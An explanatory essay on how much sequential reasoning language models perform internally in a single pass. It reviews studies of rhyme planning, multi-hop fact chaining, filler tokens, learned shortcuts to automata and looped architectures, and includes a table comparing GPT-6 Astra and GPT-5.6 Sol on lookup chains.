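A language model produces one token at a time, but the second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the first. The model can choose that word early and write towards it, or look for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the word early.

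*What's the plan?* (2026) found similar circuits in open models. It tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and required two kinds of evidence. At the end of the first line, the model had to represent the coming rhyme, and that representation had to influence the words leading up to the rhyme. A question whose answer is "elephant" allows a similar test, because the model has to choose "an" instead of "a" before it writes the noun.

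Other work suggests that most models do less planning than this. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. In all three, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal values at the line break, and its predictions were better for larger models. But changing those values affected the final word in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others relied throughout on the rhyming word in the first line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise found that larger Qwen-3 models start the second line with little planning, and that features signalling the end of a line become active about halfway through.

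In the models that kept referring back to the first line, producing the rhyme is closer to recall than to planning. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the plan has very few dependent steps. The model chooses a suitable word and then writes towards it, and a longer line adds more words but doesn't lengthen the chain of reasoning.

### Combining facts without writing

Questions that chain several facts are a better test of depth. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model can find the year and then the host, but it might also guess the United States from texts that mention both the country and Johansson. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

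*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) removed the shortcut by teaching models invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could if one of the facts was real. A model can therefore know two facts and still be unable to combine them in one pass.

One possible reason is where the network stores its facts. If the first lookup finishes in a late layer and the second fact is available only in an early one, the network cannot retrieve it. It would need a second copy of the fact in its later layers, so each additional lookup may require a larger network as well as a deeper one.

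By September 2026, the best models could chain more facts. In an informal test with 24 prompts, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and told both to answer immediately. The API reported no reasoning tokens. One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The questions identified the inventor as the person Belgrade's airport is named after, and some versions described Belgrade indirectly.

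| How the question identifies Belgrade | Lookups needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 answers. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five lookups and Sol's at two or three. Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the full answers. They may still have merged some neighbouring facts, which would act like macro-actions. The link between Ulm and the Danube, for instance, barely reduced Astra's accuracy.

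The jump is larger in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty at which a model that writes no reasoning solves half of competition problems, with difficulty expressed as the time people need. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

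This does not mean that Astra can do half an hour of sequential reasoning in one pass. People spend much of their time trying approaches that a network can try in parallel, or rediscovering facts that it can recall. Subramani points out that Astra fails on some chains of facts that an informed person could work through in under two minutes.

Tests with filler tokens suggest that some of the work in solving math problems can be done in parallel. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% if the prompt included irrelevant text such as a list of numbers. Filler adds no layers, so the extra correct answers must come from parallel computation.

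Without knowing Astra's architecture, outsiders cannot tell how much of its large improvement over Sol comes from extra serial steps and how much from better use of each layer. Subramani suspects that Astra runs its layers in a loop, which would let it use the same stored facts several times. Raschka treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours. OpenAI says the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would not rule out a small number of loops.

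### Learned shortcuts and longer problems

Training can find a shallow solution to a sequential task by itself. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) trained shallow transformers to simulate finite automata, and the networks learned to reproduce T sequential steps in far fewer than T layers.

The paper also examined how brittle these shortcuts are. In the lamp problem, for example, a network can count the switch flips in parallel and then learn whether each count leaves the lamp on or off. If every training example has between 10 and 30 flips, the training data does not teach it the right answer for 35. A network that had learned to update the lamp's state one flip at a time would not have this problem.

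*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports similar failures in newer experiments with five versions of one network trained to find routes through graphs. An ordinary version, one with filler tokens and one with a written chain of thought all did well on routes of the lengths they had trained on, but did badly on longer ones because they relied largely on local features of the graph. Writing out the steps therefore did not ensure that the network learned a general method.

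The other two versions fed their internal state back into the network. They did better on longer routes, and their internal values suggested that they marked reachable places step by step outwards from the start. This method is serial, although repeated squaring can solve the same problem in fewer sequential rounds. So a network may use one round per step even when the problem does not require it.

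*SanSi* (2026) measured how many more steps a model can handle with each extra loop. In one of its tasks, each person in a chain says whether another person lies or tells the truth, and the model has to decide whether the last person is honest. The researchers trained a looped model on chains of up to eight steps and tested it on chains of up to 16. They counted a length as solved if accuracy was at least 75% at that length and every shorter one. The model solved chains of up to 3 steps with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four.

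We would expect this almost linear growth from serial computation. Qwen3.5-4B, which has about three times as many parameters but makes only one pass, reached 3 steps. With four times as much training, it still did no better than chance on chains longer than those in its training data.

A shallow circuit can solve the problems that the single-pass network failed on. If we know whether the first person is honest, the answer depends only on whether the number of accusations of lying is odd or even. This is the same as the lamp problem, which a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can solve at any length. The network failed to learn a solution that such a circuit can compute, so a network's failure on long problems is weak evidence that the problems need depth.

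Developers can also try to move reasoning into a model's weights by training it on written chains of thought and then teaching it to answer without them. This can work when the task parallelizes or when the same conclusions recur. *Ceiling of a Task* points out that if NC1 is not contained in TC0, this approach cannot work for new instances of some serial tasks, because the trained model still answers in one pass.
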